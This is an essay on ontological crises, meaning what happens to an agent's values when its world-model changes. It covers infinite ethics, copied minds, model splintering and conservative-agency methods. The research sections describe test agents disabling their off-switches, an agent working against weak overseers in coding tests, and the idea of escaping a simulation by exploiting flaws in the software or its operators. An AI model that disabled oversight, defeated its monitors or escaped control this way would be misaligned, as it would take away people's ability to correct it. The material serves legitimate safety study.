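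The safeguard of a fixed purpose would have been the main danger for the medieval altruist. If he had founded a trust to save souls, and nobody could amend its purpose, the trust might by now be very rich and still paying for conversions. Institutions can last that long, since the King's School in Canterbury dates from 597. A trust to do whatever its trustees judged best for future people could have moved its money into science, though that discretion would also have made the money easier to steal.

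Yamada proposes safeguards against what he calls ontological lock-in, which happens when institutions can no longer revise their picture of what exists. He recommends that they support rival research programmes and make their own assumptions easier to revise. These safeguards are the most useful part of his proposal for someone facing irreversible choices, and they don't depend on the angle. The founder of a trust has reason to adopt them just from suspecting that some word in its charter may turn out to refer to nothing.

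### Values that point at hidden variables

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) helps explain why the altruist might not suspect this. Wentworth argues that people value hidden variables in their own models of the world. A mother wants her son to be happy, but she can only infer his happiness from his face, his voice and what she knows about his life. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, such a variable corresponds to in the world or in somebody else's model.

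Let $Z$ be the hidden variable someone cares about, $x$ what they have observed and $a$ an action. They choose the action with the highest value of

$$E[u(Z)\mid x,a].$$

A missionary who believes that baptism saves souls can count baptisms, estimate how many souls each journey will save, and plan the next one, all within his own model of the world. His estimates may respond sensibly to evidence and be consistent with one another, even though nothing outside his head corresponds to the souls he is counting.

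A commenter on one of Wei Dai's posts observed that it is much harder to deal with something that isn't real than with something that is merely not fundamental. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people's values survive new physics because those values concern high-level things such as tables. That doesn't help the missionary, since a soul is as high-level as a table. Yudkowsky's rule for rescuing a value doesn't help either, because it applies when something turns out to consist of something else, and if there are no souls, they don't consist of anything.

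The missionary could, however, have checked whether independent ways of measuring salvation agree, a test that worked for temperature. Two theologians from rival churches might give very different accounts of who had been saved, and no third measurement would settle the matter. Disagreement doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure, since people also disagree about whether a quiet man is happy. But it is a warning the missionary could have noticed without modern science, and a reason not to do anything permanent that depends on the number of souls saved.

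### After losing a faith

Dai doubts that losing faith in God is a severe ontological crisis, or even one at all. A believer's picture of the world contains gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and an atheist's is the special case with zero gods. The two pictures are much closer to each other than either is to a picture of a world made only of particles.

He is right about the two pictures of the world, but the change in someone's values can be much larger. A commenter on his post considers a believer who cares first about not displeasing God, and uses all other preferences only to break ties. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of displeasing God, so exact ties almost never happen. The other preferences therefore rarely affect the believer's choices, except where the believer thinks God shares them. If the believer stops believing in God, those preferences determine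 every choice. They may be confused or contradictory, and the believer would have had little occasion to find out.

Few believers are like this. Most love their children for their own sake and would still love them after becoming atheists. Dai's view therefore seems right for most people who lose their faith, but wrong for the strictest believers, who are also the most likely to have done something drastic because of their faith.

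*Religious Residue*, by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021), gives some evidence about what remains after people leave a religion. The study compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people. The formerly religious differed from both other groups in how they thought, felt and behaved, and tended to fall between them. They were also still relatively likely to do things like volunteering.

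These results fit the idea that people keep much of what they valued and find other reasons for it. But comparing groups can't show how any one person's values changed, and people who leave a religion may have differed from other believers all along. Someone can also keep volunteering out of habit, or because their friends do. The surveys are better evidence that people carry on with their lives after losing their faith than that they translate their old values into new terms.

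Another commenter on Dai's post described going through this process. After concluding that the universe had no meaning, this person became depressed and saw no point in existing. About two weeks later, they decided that they cared about things simply because their genes and brain were set up to care, and they came to see this as an improvement. This is one person's recollection, and other people take far longer to recover or never do. But it suggests a modest reason to put off permanent decisions during such a period, one that doesn't depend on any theory of value.

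### If no translation exists

De Blanc's translation procedure always returns an answer, but Dai thinks people should take more seriously the possibility that there is no good one. Most people don't want their deepest values to be arbitrary, so they would accept a translation only if it followed from some principle. But evolution assembled the human picture of the world from many mismatched parts, and there may be no principled way to translate values stated in those terms. In that case, he suggests, people may be in the same position as the coin robot, and their feeling that nothing matters may be legitimate. He grants that it might be premature to conclude this.

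One reader replied that there are too many translations rather than too few. If we require only that the coin robot, with its new physics, still collect coins in an ordinary house, many utility functions over particles would qualify. Further requirements would rule some out, but there is no obvious reason they should rule out all of them, unless we insist that only one translation can be acceptable.

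This reply works well for coins but is weaker for souls, because it starts from cases in which the old goal clearly succeeded, and the missionary never saved a soul. If he started from what he used to count as successes, he might go on maximizing baptisms, which isn't really what he wanted. He would do better to ask why he wanted to save souls. If he didn't want people to suffer, he can still try to help them, but if he wanted only to obey God, there may be nothing left of his goal to translate.

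The coin robot did no damage when it halted, but Dai notes that a person who can't translate their values may do something worse. One commenter mentioned two forum members who wanted to exterminate nearly all animals out of compassion for their suffering. They cared a great deal about suffering, so this was not nihilism, but the extermination would have been about as irreversible as an action can be.

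### Acting as though something matters

The philosopher Jacob Ross, in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), argues that people can set nihilism aside when they decide what to do, even if they think it is probably true. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that something matters, and that if it does, one option is better than another by $\Delta$. If nothing matters, neither option is better. The expected difference between them is therefore

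$$p\,\Delta+(1-p)\times 0=p\,\Delta.$$

For any $p$ above zero, this has the same sign as $\Delta$. Only the possibilities in which something matters can affect the choice.

The calculation treats nihilism as the view that all options are equally good. A stricter nihilist would say that options have no value at all, not even zero. The second term and the total are then undefined, much as the coin robot's software produced an error instead of a low score. Ross can avoid this with the principle that if one theory ranks two options and the other doesn't, people may follow the one that does. But MacAskill objects in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that this principle can lead to circular preferences.

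A rule of this kind could lead an agent in a circle. Suppose that A is better than B on one theory, B is better than C on a second, and C is better than A on a third, and that no theory ranks the remaining option. Comparing the options two at a time would lead someone from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C. Total nihilism doesn't cause this problem on its own, because it doesn't rank any options. But an ontological crisis often leaves a goal that ranks only some options, and an agent with several partly translated goals could go round the same kind of circle.

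Even if Ross is right, his argument doesn't make caution more attractive. Suppose an agent can make one of two things permanent, and each is equally likely to be the one that matters. The right choice is worth 10 if made now and 9 if made later, and the wrong one is worth nothing.

| Situation | Choose now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Something certainly matters, and reflection will reveal what | 5 | 9 |
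| 10% chance that something matters, and reflection would reveal what | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% chance that something matters, but reflection would not reveal what | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A high probability of nihilism reduces the stakes but doesn't change which option is better. Waiting is better in the first two situations because the agent will learn something useful, and worse in the third because it won't. Ross's argument does show that an agent that has lost its old values can't justify rushing into something permanent on the grounds that nothing matters, because if nothing matters, it has no reason to do that either.

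The same argument can also go badly wrong. The medieval altruist might reason that if there are no souls, then nothing matters, so he should act as though there are. But the people he means to convert by force would suffer whether or not they have souls, and he may later decide that their suffering matters. Suppose forced conversion is worth 10 if souls exist and −30 if they don't, and he thinks the two equally likely. Its expected value is −10, but he would calculate it as 5 if he assumed that nothing matters without souls.

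He can safely ignore the possibility that nothing matters only after he has considered what might matter besides souls. If he can expect to think of more such things, he has a reason to wait. This assumes he gives a saved soul finite value. If he gives it infinite value, as Yamada supposes he would, no finite amount of suffering could outweigh even a tiny chance of saving one.

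## Copied minds and an infinite universe: when what matters cannot be counted

The medieval altruist's goal failed because there were no souls to save. People and their welfare certainly exist, but a better world-model might still make it impossible to say how many people there are or how much welfare they have. An agent needs those numbers if it wants to help as many people as possible or to add as much good as possible.

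### One person, a thousand copies

Wei Dai, who invented the coin-collecting robot, thinks human values also depend on a few basic items in people's everyday model of the world. The model contains oneself, other people and inanimate matter, with pain as a kind of label on a person. A selfish person only has to treat the item marked "self" differently. To be selfish, an AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of which particles were itself. People have never had to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain, or to a particular person, because so far nearly every mind has come with its own body. Dai doubts they can keep avoiding the question in a future where they run huge numbers of copies of themselves on strange hardware, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

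A commenter on his post applied this to equality. Someone who wants everyone's views to count equally has to decide whether each copy of a person gets a vote, and how many votes two merged minds should have.

Suppose that Ana has 999 identical copies, each with its own body, and lives in a town with 500 other people. The town votes on a proposal that Ana and her copies support and the other 500 people oppose. Ana's side wins by 1,000 to 500 if the town counts bodies and loses by 1 to 500 if it counts distinct minds, even though nobody disagrees about any fact.

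The town could adopt an arbitrary compromise, such as giving $n$ copies of a person $\sqrt{n}$ votes. Ana would then get about 32 votes and lose, but she could win by making more than 250,000 copies. The town could instead count only distinct minds, but if different memories make minds distinct, Ana would have a majority as soon as 501 of her copies had eaten different breakfasts.

The town might do better to ask what voting is for, as Sotala suggests people did with ownership when aeroplanes arrived. One purpose is to pool judgement. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a reservoir is safe, independently of the others, and Ana's copies all reach the same conclusion. If the town counts bodies, Ana decides alone and is right 60 per cent of the time, whereas if it counts distinct minds, the majority is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

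But people also vote to protect their interests. If the proposal would hurt every one of Ana's copies, counting them as a single mind ignores 999 of the 1,000 who would suffer (unless a thousand identical pains are no worse than one, which is disputed). The town may want different rules for different questions, but it can't adopt them if its constitution permanently fixes one way of counting. A permanent rule of one vote per body would give control of the town to whoever could afford the most copies. Even a rule that could be amended might be permanent in practice, because Ana could use her majority to block any amendment.

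### Filling the available space

Deciding how to use resources raises the same problem. A civilization with enough computers to run 1,500 minds for a century could fill them with copies of the happiest mind it knows, which has a lifetime welfare of 10, or with different minds whose lifetime welfare averages 8.

| Use of the computers | Value if bodies count | Value if distinct minds count |
|---|---|---|
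| 1,500 copies of the happiest mind | 15,000 | 10 |
| 1,500 different minds | 12,000 | 12,000 |

A "body" here is a running copy. Copies are a quarter better than different minds on one way of counting and nearly worthless on the other, so filling the computers with them is a gamble. Different minds are a fairly good choice either way, which limits what the civilization can gain by waiting. Suppose the two ways of counting are equally likely to be right, the numbers in the two columns are on the same scale, and each year of delay loses 1 per cent of the value. Waiting is then better than running different minds immediately only if the civilization can settle the question within about eleven years.

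Whether a civilization could undo a mistake also depends on how it counts copies. If distinct minds count, it can delete 1,499 of the copies and reuse the space without losing anything, but if bodies count, doing so would kill 1,499 people. A civilization that didn't know which was right could hardly delete them, so it should treat creating minds as nearly irreversible.

### People who exist now

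In *Ontological Crises*, the blogger Peter McCluskey tries to describe a crisis that he doesn't know how he would want to resolve. He imagines a powerful AI whose ethics counts only people who exist at present. (He notes that more sophisticated advocates of similar views treat future people as real.) The AI's programmer assumed, as in Newtonian physics, that the whole universe shares a single present. He made the AI accept changes to its ethics only from him, and he has since died. People from Earth have begun to settle other galaxies, and the AI has to use relativity to make decisions about them.

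According to relativity, observers who move at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. At ordinary speeds, the disagreement is approximately

$$\Delta t=\frac{v}{c}\cdot\frac{d}{c},$$

where $v$ is their relative speed along the line to the event, $d$ is its distance and $c$ is the speed of light. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Two instances of the AI that differ in speed by 30 kilometres a second, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, would disagree by about 250 years about what is happening there now. Even the Earth's rotation can shift the answer by nearly three years in each direction, so settlers could move in and out of moral relevance every day.

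McCluskey considers several ways out, four of which draw the line at different births:

| Rule | People born in Andromeda who count today |
|---|---|
| The AI's own reference frame | Those born before a "now" that shifts with the AI's motion |
| A standard reference frame | Those born before "now" in that frame |
| Births inside the AI's past light cone, the region from which light could have reached it | Those born at least 2.5 million years ago |
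| Births outside the AI's future light cone, the region it could still affect | Everyone born up to 2.5 million years from now |

If the settlers arrived recently, the past-light-cone rule counts nobody born there. The future-light-cone rule may count astronomical numbers of their descendants, which McCluskey expects many supporters of the original ethics to dislike. Choosing a standard reference frame looks arbitrary. The AI might instead conclude that dates of birth don't matter morally, or guess what its programmer would have chosen if he had given up his view. In either case, people would have little control over the AI's ethics, which McCluskey finds unsettling. He says all the options seem somewhat counter-intuitive, but doesn't claim that any of them is wrong.

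This AI already has the right physics, so better physics won't help it. Using its own reference frame is probably closest to what the programmer wrote. But to judge the alternatives, it needs to know why he cared about the present, and he is dead. He could have avoided much of the trouble by letting somebody else amend the AI's ethics. Delay alone is a poor substitute, because the set of people who count grows over time under all four rules. If the AI waits to decide whether to send a self-replicating probe to Andromeda, it will be deciding for a different population.

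### When the total is infinite

Counting can fail even when everyone agrees about what to count. Suppose the universe has infinitely many inhabited locations, with a welfare of 1 at each. In a second universe the welfare is 2 at each. The second is plainly better, but

$$1+1+1+\cdots=\infty \quad\text{and}\quad 2+2+2+\cdots=\infty.$$

Adding 5 units of welfare at one location changes neither total. In *Infinite Ethics*, Nick Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis.

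If some lives are bad, the total may also depend on the order of counting, even though the order doesn't affect anyone's life. Suppose there are infinitely many happy people with a welfare of 1 and infinitely many miserable people with a welfare of −1. If we count them alternately, starting with a happy person, the running total stays between 0 and 1. If we count two happy people for every miserable one, it grows without limit, and if we do the reverse, it falls without limit.

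Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, explain why the universe could contain an infinite amount of value or disvalue. Inflation, an influential but disputed theory of the early universe, implies that it does. So do some versions of the standard cosmological model, on which the universe lasts forever and random fluctuations can go on producing life. Even a small chance that one of these theories is true causes a problem, because if there is a one-in-a-million chance of infinite welfare whatever an agent does, the expected total is infinite for all its options.

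On either of these pictures, the universe also contains infinitely many near-perfect duplicates of everything in it, including Ana, so counting bodies gives an infinite total. If there are only finitely many possible minds of human size, counting distinct minds instead gives a finite total. But if each of those minds exists somewhere, nobody can change that total, because every life that anyone could bring about is already being lived elsewhere.

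### Comparing worlds without adding them up

Several repairs can tell the world of ones from the world of twos, and also register a small improvement:

| Method | World of ones | World of twos | Effect of adding 5 at location $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary total | $\infty$ | $\infty$ | None |
| Comparing location by location | – | Better by 1 at every location | 5 |
| Expanding a region until it contains $n$ locations | $n$ | $2n$ | 5, once the region reaches $k$ |
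| Halving the weight at each successive location | 1 | 2 | $5/2^k$ |

The least controversial method is to subtract before adding. For each location $l$, an agent takes the difference in value between outcomes $a$ and $b$, then sums the differences:

$$\sum_l \bigl(V_a(l)-V_b(l)\bigr).$$

If the sum is positive no matter what order the terms are added in, $a$ is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this principle Sum of Differences and report that almost every proposal in the field implies it. It does not settle which option is better when the differences have no definite sum, for example when $a$ is better by 1 at every even-numbered location and worse by 1 at every odd-numbered one.

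The method also requires a decision about what a location is. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues for comparing worlds person by person, so that if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that one is better. Wilkinson prefers to compare positions in space and time. The two approaches can conflict. For example, in an endless row of rooms numbered in both directions, person $k$ lives in room $k$ and has a welfare of $k$. Everyone then moves two rooms up and gains 1 unit of welfare. Room $n$ now contains person $n-2$, whose welfare is $n-1$, so every person is better off by 1 and every room is worse off by 1.

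Whether to compare worlds person by person or place by place is a choice of ontology, and copying makes it harder. If one world contains Ana and another contains a thousand copies of her, someone comparing them person by person has to decide which copy, if any, is Ana.

Some pairs of worlds will stay unranked even after that decision. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, a 2024 paper, considers rankings that satisfy a strong form of Askell's principle and permutation invariance. Permutation invariance requires that swapping people's positions in the same way in both worlds never changes which world is better. For example, two worlds might contain the same people, numbered from 1 upwards. In the first world, the even-numbered people have a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0. In the second, the odd-numbered people have 1 and the rest have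 0.

Suppose the even world is better. Swapping each even-numbered person with an odd-numbered one in both worlds turns each world into the other, so the odd world must also be better, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, the odd world can't be better. The two worlds can't be equally good either. If they were, lowering person 2's welfare to 0 would make the even world worse than the odd one. But the even world would still have infinitely many happy people, so we could pair them off with the odd-numbered people and swap again, which would reverse the ranking and give another contradiction. Anyone who accepts both conditions therefore has to leave these two worlds unranked.

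### Expanding regions and unequal weights

An agent can compare more pairs of worlds if it considers how people are arranged in space. It draws a sphere around some point, adds up the welfare inside for each world, and checks which total stays higher as the sphere grows. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, an abstract for a 2018 conference, describes this approach, known as expansionism, as the leading proposed solution.

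Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, goes further by giving infinite totals numerical values. He uses the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones, and represents a sum by its sequence of running totals. If the locations are in a row, the running totals for the world of ones are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this sequence represents an infinite number $\omega$. The world of twos gives 2, 4, 6 and so on, which represents $2\omega$. Adding 5 at one location in the world of ones gives $\omega+5$, which is larger than $\omega$.

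Some totals remain ambiguous. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions, but mathematicians can choose which sets count as large in many different ways. The running totals of

$$1-2+3-4+\cdots$$

are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the odd-numbered positions form a large set, the sum is $\omega/2+1/2$. Otherwise it is $-\omega/2$. A world with this pattern of welfare is then either infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with welfare. Ord treats the sign as indeterminate. Adding 7 to one of the terms still raises the sum by exactly 7 on every choice, so an agent can know that it has improved a world without knowing whether the world is good.

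The sphere's starting point can also matter. On a line with a welfare of 1 per unit of length to the right of zero and −1 to the left, a region that grows equally in both directions from zero always has a total of 0. If it starts from 5, the total settles at 10, and if it starts from −5, the total settles at −10. This world is therefore as good as an empty one, better or worse, depending on where the count begins. Physical space has no known centre to start from, and observers moving at different speeds also disagree about what a region contains at a given moment, which was McCluskey's problem. Ord concludes that his theory would need much more development before it could work in a physically realistic universe, and he can't see how to apply it to a set of people with no spatial arrangement.

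Weighting makes the totals finite by counting some locations less than others. If the first location has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, the world of ones has a value of 1 and the world of twos has a value of 2. But this weighting is not impartial, because helping someone at the first location matters about 500 million times as much as giving the same help at the thirtieth. Some partiality may be unavoidable. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (*Noûs*, 2026) argues that anyone who is rational and wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

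Discounting future welfare is a familiar way of weighting. At 1 per cent a year, a person who lives a thousand years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a person today. An agent that discounts like this can rank its options in an infinite future, but it loses much of its reason to delay irreversible choices, because the people who would benefit from open options in the distant future count for so little.

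The essay *On infinite ethics* finds that existing proposals tend to leave a great many choices unranked, conflict with plausible principles, or both. Waiting for a perfect theory would be a mistake, because some of the principles people want are provably inconsistent with each other. Further reflection might still help people decide which to give up.

### What an infinite universe does to the case for waiting

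In the dam example, the quasi-option value was 3, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it. If the rest of the universe contains infinite welfare, both totals are infinite and their difference is undefined. But the planner can subtract location by location instead, so the rest of the universe cancels out and the quasi-option value is 3 again.

In practice, the planner's choice might affect distant places in ways nobody can foresee. To allow for this, Tarsney and Wilkinson extend Sum of Differences to probabilities. For options $a$ and $b$, the agent calculates

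$$\sum_{v,l} v\times\bigl(P_a(V(l)=v)-P_b(V(l)=v)\bigr),$$

where $P_a(V(l)=v)$ is the probability that location $l$ has value $v$ if the agent chooses $a$. Suppose a distant planet will flourish if a coin lands heads under one option, and if it lands tails under the other. The choice may well affect what happens there, but the probability of flourishing is one half either way, so the term for that planet is zero. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that an agent who can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if nothing else existed, and they think this is approximately true of people.

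That is a good answer to paralysis when the choice involves dams, constitutions or computers full of minds, but it doesn't cover options with infinite predictable effects. Tarsney and Wilkinson write in the abstract of another version of the chapter that physical scenarios with such effects are improbable but not impossible, and that these scenarios leave substantial problems unresolved.

Suppose a civilization can either start a process today that will forever benefit people at even-numbered locations, or study the matter for a century and then start one that will benefit people at odd-numbered locations. The two conditions that left the even and odd worlds unranked imply that waiting is not better than acting, worse than it, or equally good. A small extra benefit from waiting would not make the options comparable, just as lowering person 2's welfare did not make the worlds comparable.

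Assigning infinite values and maximizing them doesn't give a general reason to wait either. On many theories, including Ord's, even the smallest finite chance of an infinitely valuable outcome outweighs any finite benefit. The civilization should then study for a century if that would raise the chance of such an outcome by one in a trillion, whatever finite benefits it gave up by waiting. But if acting today would raise the chance by two in a trillion, it should act today, even if it understands very little.

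### Universes larger than this one

Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2018, is about how a larger conception of reality might change what is worth doing with this universe's resources. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might plan to turn all available matter and energy into places for people to live. Dai suggests looking for sources of value that could be far greater.

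Dai's main example is that people may live in a simulation run by a computer in a much larger or richer universe. He thinks this is likely if Tegmark is right that every mathematical structure physically exists, since many of those structures would contain simulations of our universe. The people inside might escape by exploiting a flaw in the software or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also release them out of kindness, or because they want someone to talk to. Dai suggests that a superintelligence descended from humanity could spend some of this universe's resources searching for larger universes it could influence and working out what to do about them, if that proved advisable.

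A civilization that had already used all its resources would have none left for the search. Suppose those resources are worth 100 if they are all turned into good lives now, and holding back 1 per cent gives up 1. If there is a richer universe that the civilization could influence, the reserve might be worth a million. Holding it back is then worthwhile if the chance of this exceeds one in a million.

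This argument seems too easy to win, and it resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for a vast but very improbable reward. Dai isn't sure whether the comparison holds, but he replies that he isn't recommending the equivalent of paying the mugger, only that people try to reach a position from which they can work out what is right. This is a fair reply if they keep the reserve unspent while they think. It is weaker if the search itself has effects, because simulators might respond to an escape attempt by switching off the simulation. If that is as likely as a successful escape, and as bad as escaping would be good, trying to escape has no expected gain.

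Dai lists many ways to go wrong, including never thinking of influencing other universes, miscalculating the value of trying, and not knowing how to value the strange processes and entities found there. The last is an ontological crisis, and people could face it without any experiment that would show they had chosen badly. Dai therefore prioritizes improving civilization's ability to do philosophy. He also wants AI systems whose philosophical competence grows with their other abilities, so that they can help correct their users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring.

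A later reviewer of the post was more cautious and thought that people with present-day brains shouldn't take actions aimed mainly at other universes. Following that advice loses little if wiser successors will still have the opportunity. But if the opportunity has a deadline and the stakes on both sides are infinite, there is no generally accepted way yet to judge whether missing it would be a mistake.

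## Two designs for agents that expect their concepts to change

People who don't know how to value other universes can leave them alone while they think, but the builder of an artificial agent has to decide beforehand what it will do when its concepts stop fitting the world. By then, the agent may be acting too fast or too far away for anyone to step in. One design makes the agent cautious when this happens. The other lets it make firm commitments and revise them if it discovers something it had not thought of.

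### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, whose typology of ontological crises Pärnpuu reproduced, introduced the idea of "model splintering" in 2020. A model splinters when an agent moves to a new world-model and concepts that were clear in the old one become ambiguous. One of his examples, borrowed from Yudkowsky, involves smooth red cubes and furry blue eggs. Suppose a designer trains a machine by rewarding it for every red object it collects. Every red object in training is also a smooth cube, so a machine that had learned to collect cubes would behave exactly like one that had learned to collect red objects.

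To define splintering, Armstrong needs a way to compare the two models. Let $q$ be the map that takes a situation $e^*$ in the new model and describes it in the old model's terms, by leaving out the extra detail. A new reward function $R^*$ is a "refactoring" of the old one, $R$, if

$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))$$

for every situation the old model covered. Counting red objects, counting smooth objects and counting cubes all pass this test. So does any weighted average of them whose weights add up to 1. They disagree as soon as the machine meets a red egg. Armstrong says that a reward function has splintered when it has several natural refactorings that give clearly different results.

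He has to restrict the definition to natural refactorings, meaning roughly simple ones. Otherwise every new object would splinter the reward, because rules like "Count red objects, except that one over there" also fit the training. But the simplest rule isn't always the one the owner wants. A commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors. The machine should leave both alone, but a rule with that exception is less natural than one without it.

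The corridor robot's goal of standing in cell 3 splintered in this sense when the fifth cell appeared. De Blanc's procedure blended the two readings of the goal without flagging a problem, but an agent that looked for splintering would notice that the readings conflicted.

The machine would have to compare its new model with its training, not only with its previous model. If it can see only colours when it leaves the training room, "Count red objects" is the only rule it can state. If it later learns to see shapes and checks only whether that rule still makes sense, it will find no ambiguity. It has to go back to the training examples to discover that the designer might have meant cubes.

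An agent can also go wrong without any change in its model. Another commenter described a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, and then sees a white cat. The program's features and categories are the same as before, but its surroundings have changed. A designer can watch for unfamiliar surroundings from outside the agent, but can catch splintering only by building a check into the way the agent learns. The same commenter doubted that any such check would detect every danger in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree.

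When an agent does detect splintering, Armstrong suggests that it ask a person what they meant, or become more conservative the worse the splintering is. A conservative agent could choose whatever does best by the least favourable of the natural readings. Suppose the machine can crush the contents of one crate for metal:

| Crate | Score if red objects count | Score if cubes count | Worse score |
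|---|---|---|---|
| 6 red cubes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 red eggs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 red cubes and 5 blue cubes | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The conservative choice is the crate of red cubes. If the two readings are equally likely, asking first would raise the expected score from 6 to 9, because the machine would then crush either the eggs for 10 or the mixed crate for 8, depending on the answer. The answer is therefore worth up to 3 points, its quasi-option value.

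Asking a person what they meant only works if they have an answer. Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek machine to increase people's honour. The concept has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity, the duty of vengeance and several other things, and Homer could not have said which he meant, because he had no reason to separate them. Armstrong would have the agent extend its values one step at a time, as each new ambiguity arises, rather than require a moral theory that covers every possible universe. This is sensible as long as the agent does nothing at one step that prevents it from taking the next.

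### Preserving the ability to reach many goals

An agent can also keep its options open without listing the possible meanings of its goal. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the case where designers expect to have specified the goal badly and plan to correct it. Correcting the goal won't help if the agent has already broken the equipment that the right goal requires. But different goals often require the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with almost any goal that needs a clean floor. So an agent that preserves its ability to reach many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to reach the right one, even if nobody has described it yet.

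Their agent has a main reward function $R$ and a set of auxiliary ones, $R_1,\dots,R_n$. For each auxiliary goal, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did nothing but pursue goal $i$, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

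The fraction is the proportion by which an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to reach the auxiliary goals, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that change.

Suppose a robot can reach its destination quickly by shoving a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or slowly by going around it. The quick route earns 1 and the slow one 0.9. Shoving the crate changes the robot's other abilities by 30 per cent, and going around it changes them by 5 per cent. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in Turner et al., the quick route scores about 0.80 and the slow one about 0.87, so the robot goes around. If $\lambda$ is below 0.4, it shoves the crate.

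The tests used five small grid worlds. The auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to the states, so they carried no information about what the designers wanted. The results below compare an ordinary agent, an agent that is penalized only for losing abilities, and the full method, which looks several steps ahead and penalizes gaining abilities as well as losing them.

| Harm to avoid | No penalty | Penalty for losses only | Full penalty |
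|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Caused | Avoided | Avoided |
| Bumping into a person | Caused | Avoided | Avoided |
| Disabling the off-switch | Caused | Caused | Avoided |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to be smashed | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the abilities needed for different goals are closely connected, at least in worlds this small.

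An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling its off-switch preserves all of its options. If the agent were penalized only for losing abilities, it would have no reason to leave the switch alone, so Turner and colleagues also penalize gains in ability. Advice to keep options open must specify whose options, because the designers can keep the option of correcting the agent only if the agent gives up some of its own.

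An agent that looks only one step ahead also fails in the off-switch case. Suppose its sole auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step. With the discount they used, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the change is 250 when compared with actually being switched off. An agent that compares each step only with a brief delay can take an irreversible action with a penalty that barely reflects what it has given up.

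The grid worlds had few states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of much larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal led the agent to avoid many side effects while still completing its tasks, with modest overhead.

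The original method gives designers no principled way to choose $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts $\lambda$ as the agent works, raising it after each harm and lowering it slightly after each harmless action. If the fallback action is safe, this holds the long-run rate of harm to a target the user chooses. In tests on coding tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was working against them. The guarantee suits frequent mistakes that people can recover from. It doesn't rule out a single irreversible disaster, because it limits only the average rate of harm and $\lambda$ rises only after a harm has happened.

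### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, get caution from a different source, the agent's doubt about which world-model is true. Their agent ranks its models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It ignores the rest. It then picks the policy $\pi$ that does best in the worst of the models it has kept:

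$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward from $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent has four models and two plans:

| World-model | Share of belief | Value of a new plan | Value of a familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 12% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 3% | 0 | 0.3 |

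The new plan has a higher average than the familiar one, 0.75 against 0.48. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the agent keeps only A and B, and chooses the new plan. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it also keeps C. The new plan might then be worth only 0.1, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

An agent like this would rarely try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, perhaps a human, who can act on its behalf. The agent hands control to the mentor when it thinks the mentor might do substantially better than its own worst case. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, for any event in a very broad class, the designers can set $\beta$ so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never makes that event happen for the first time. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event.

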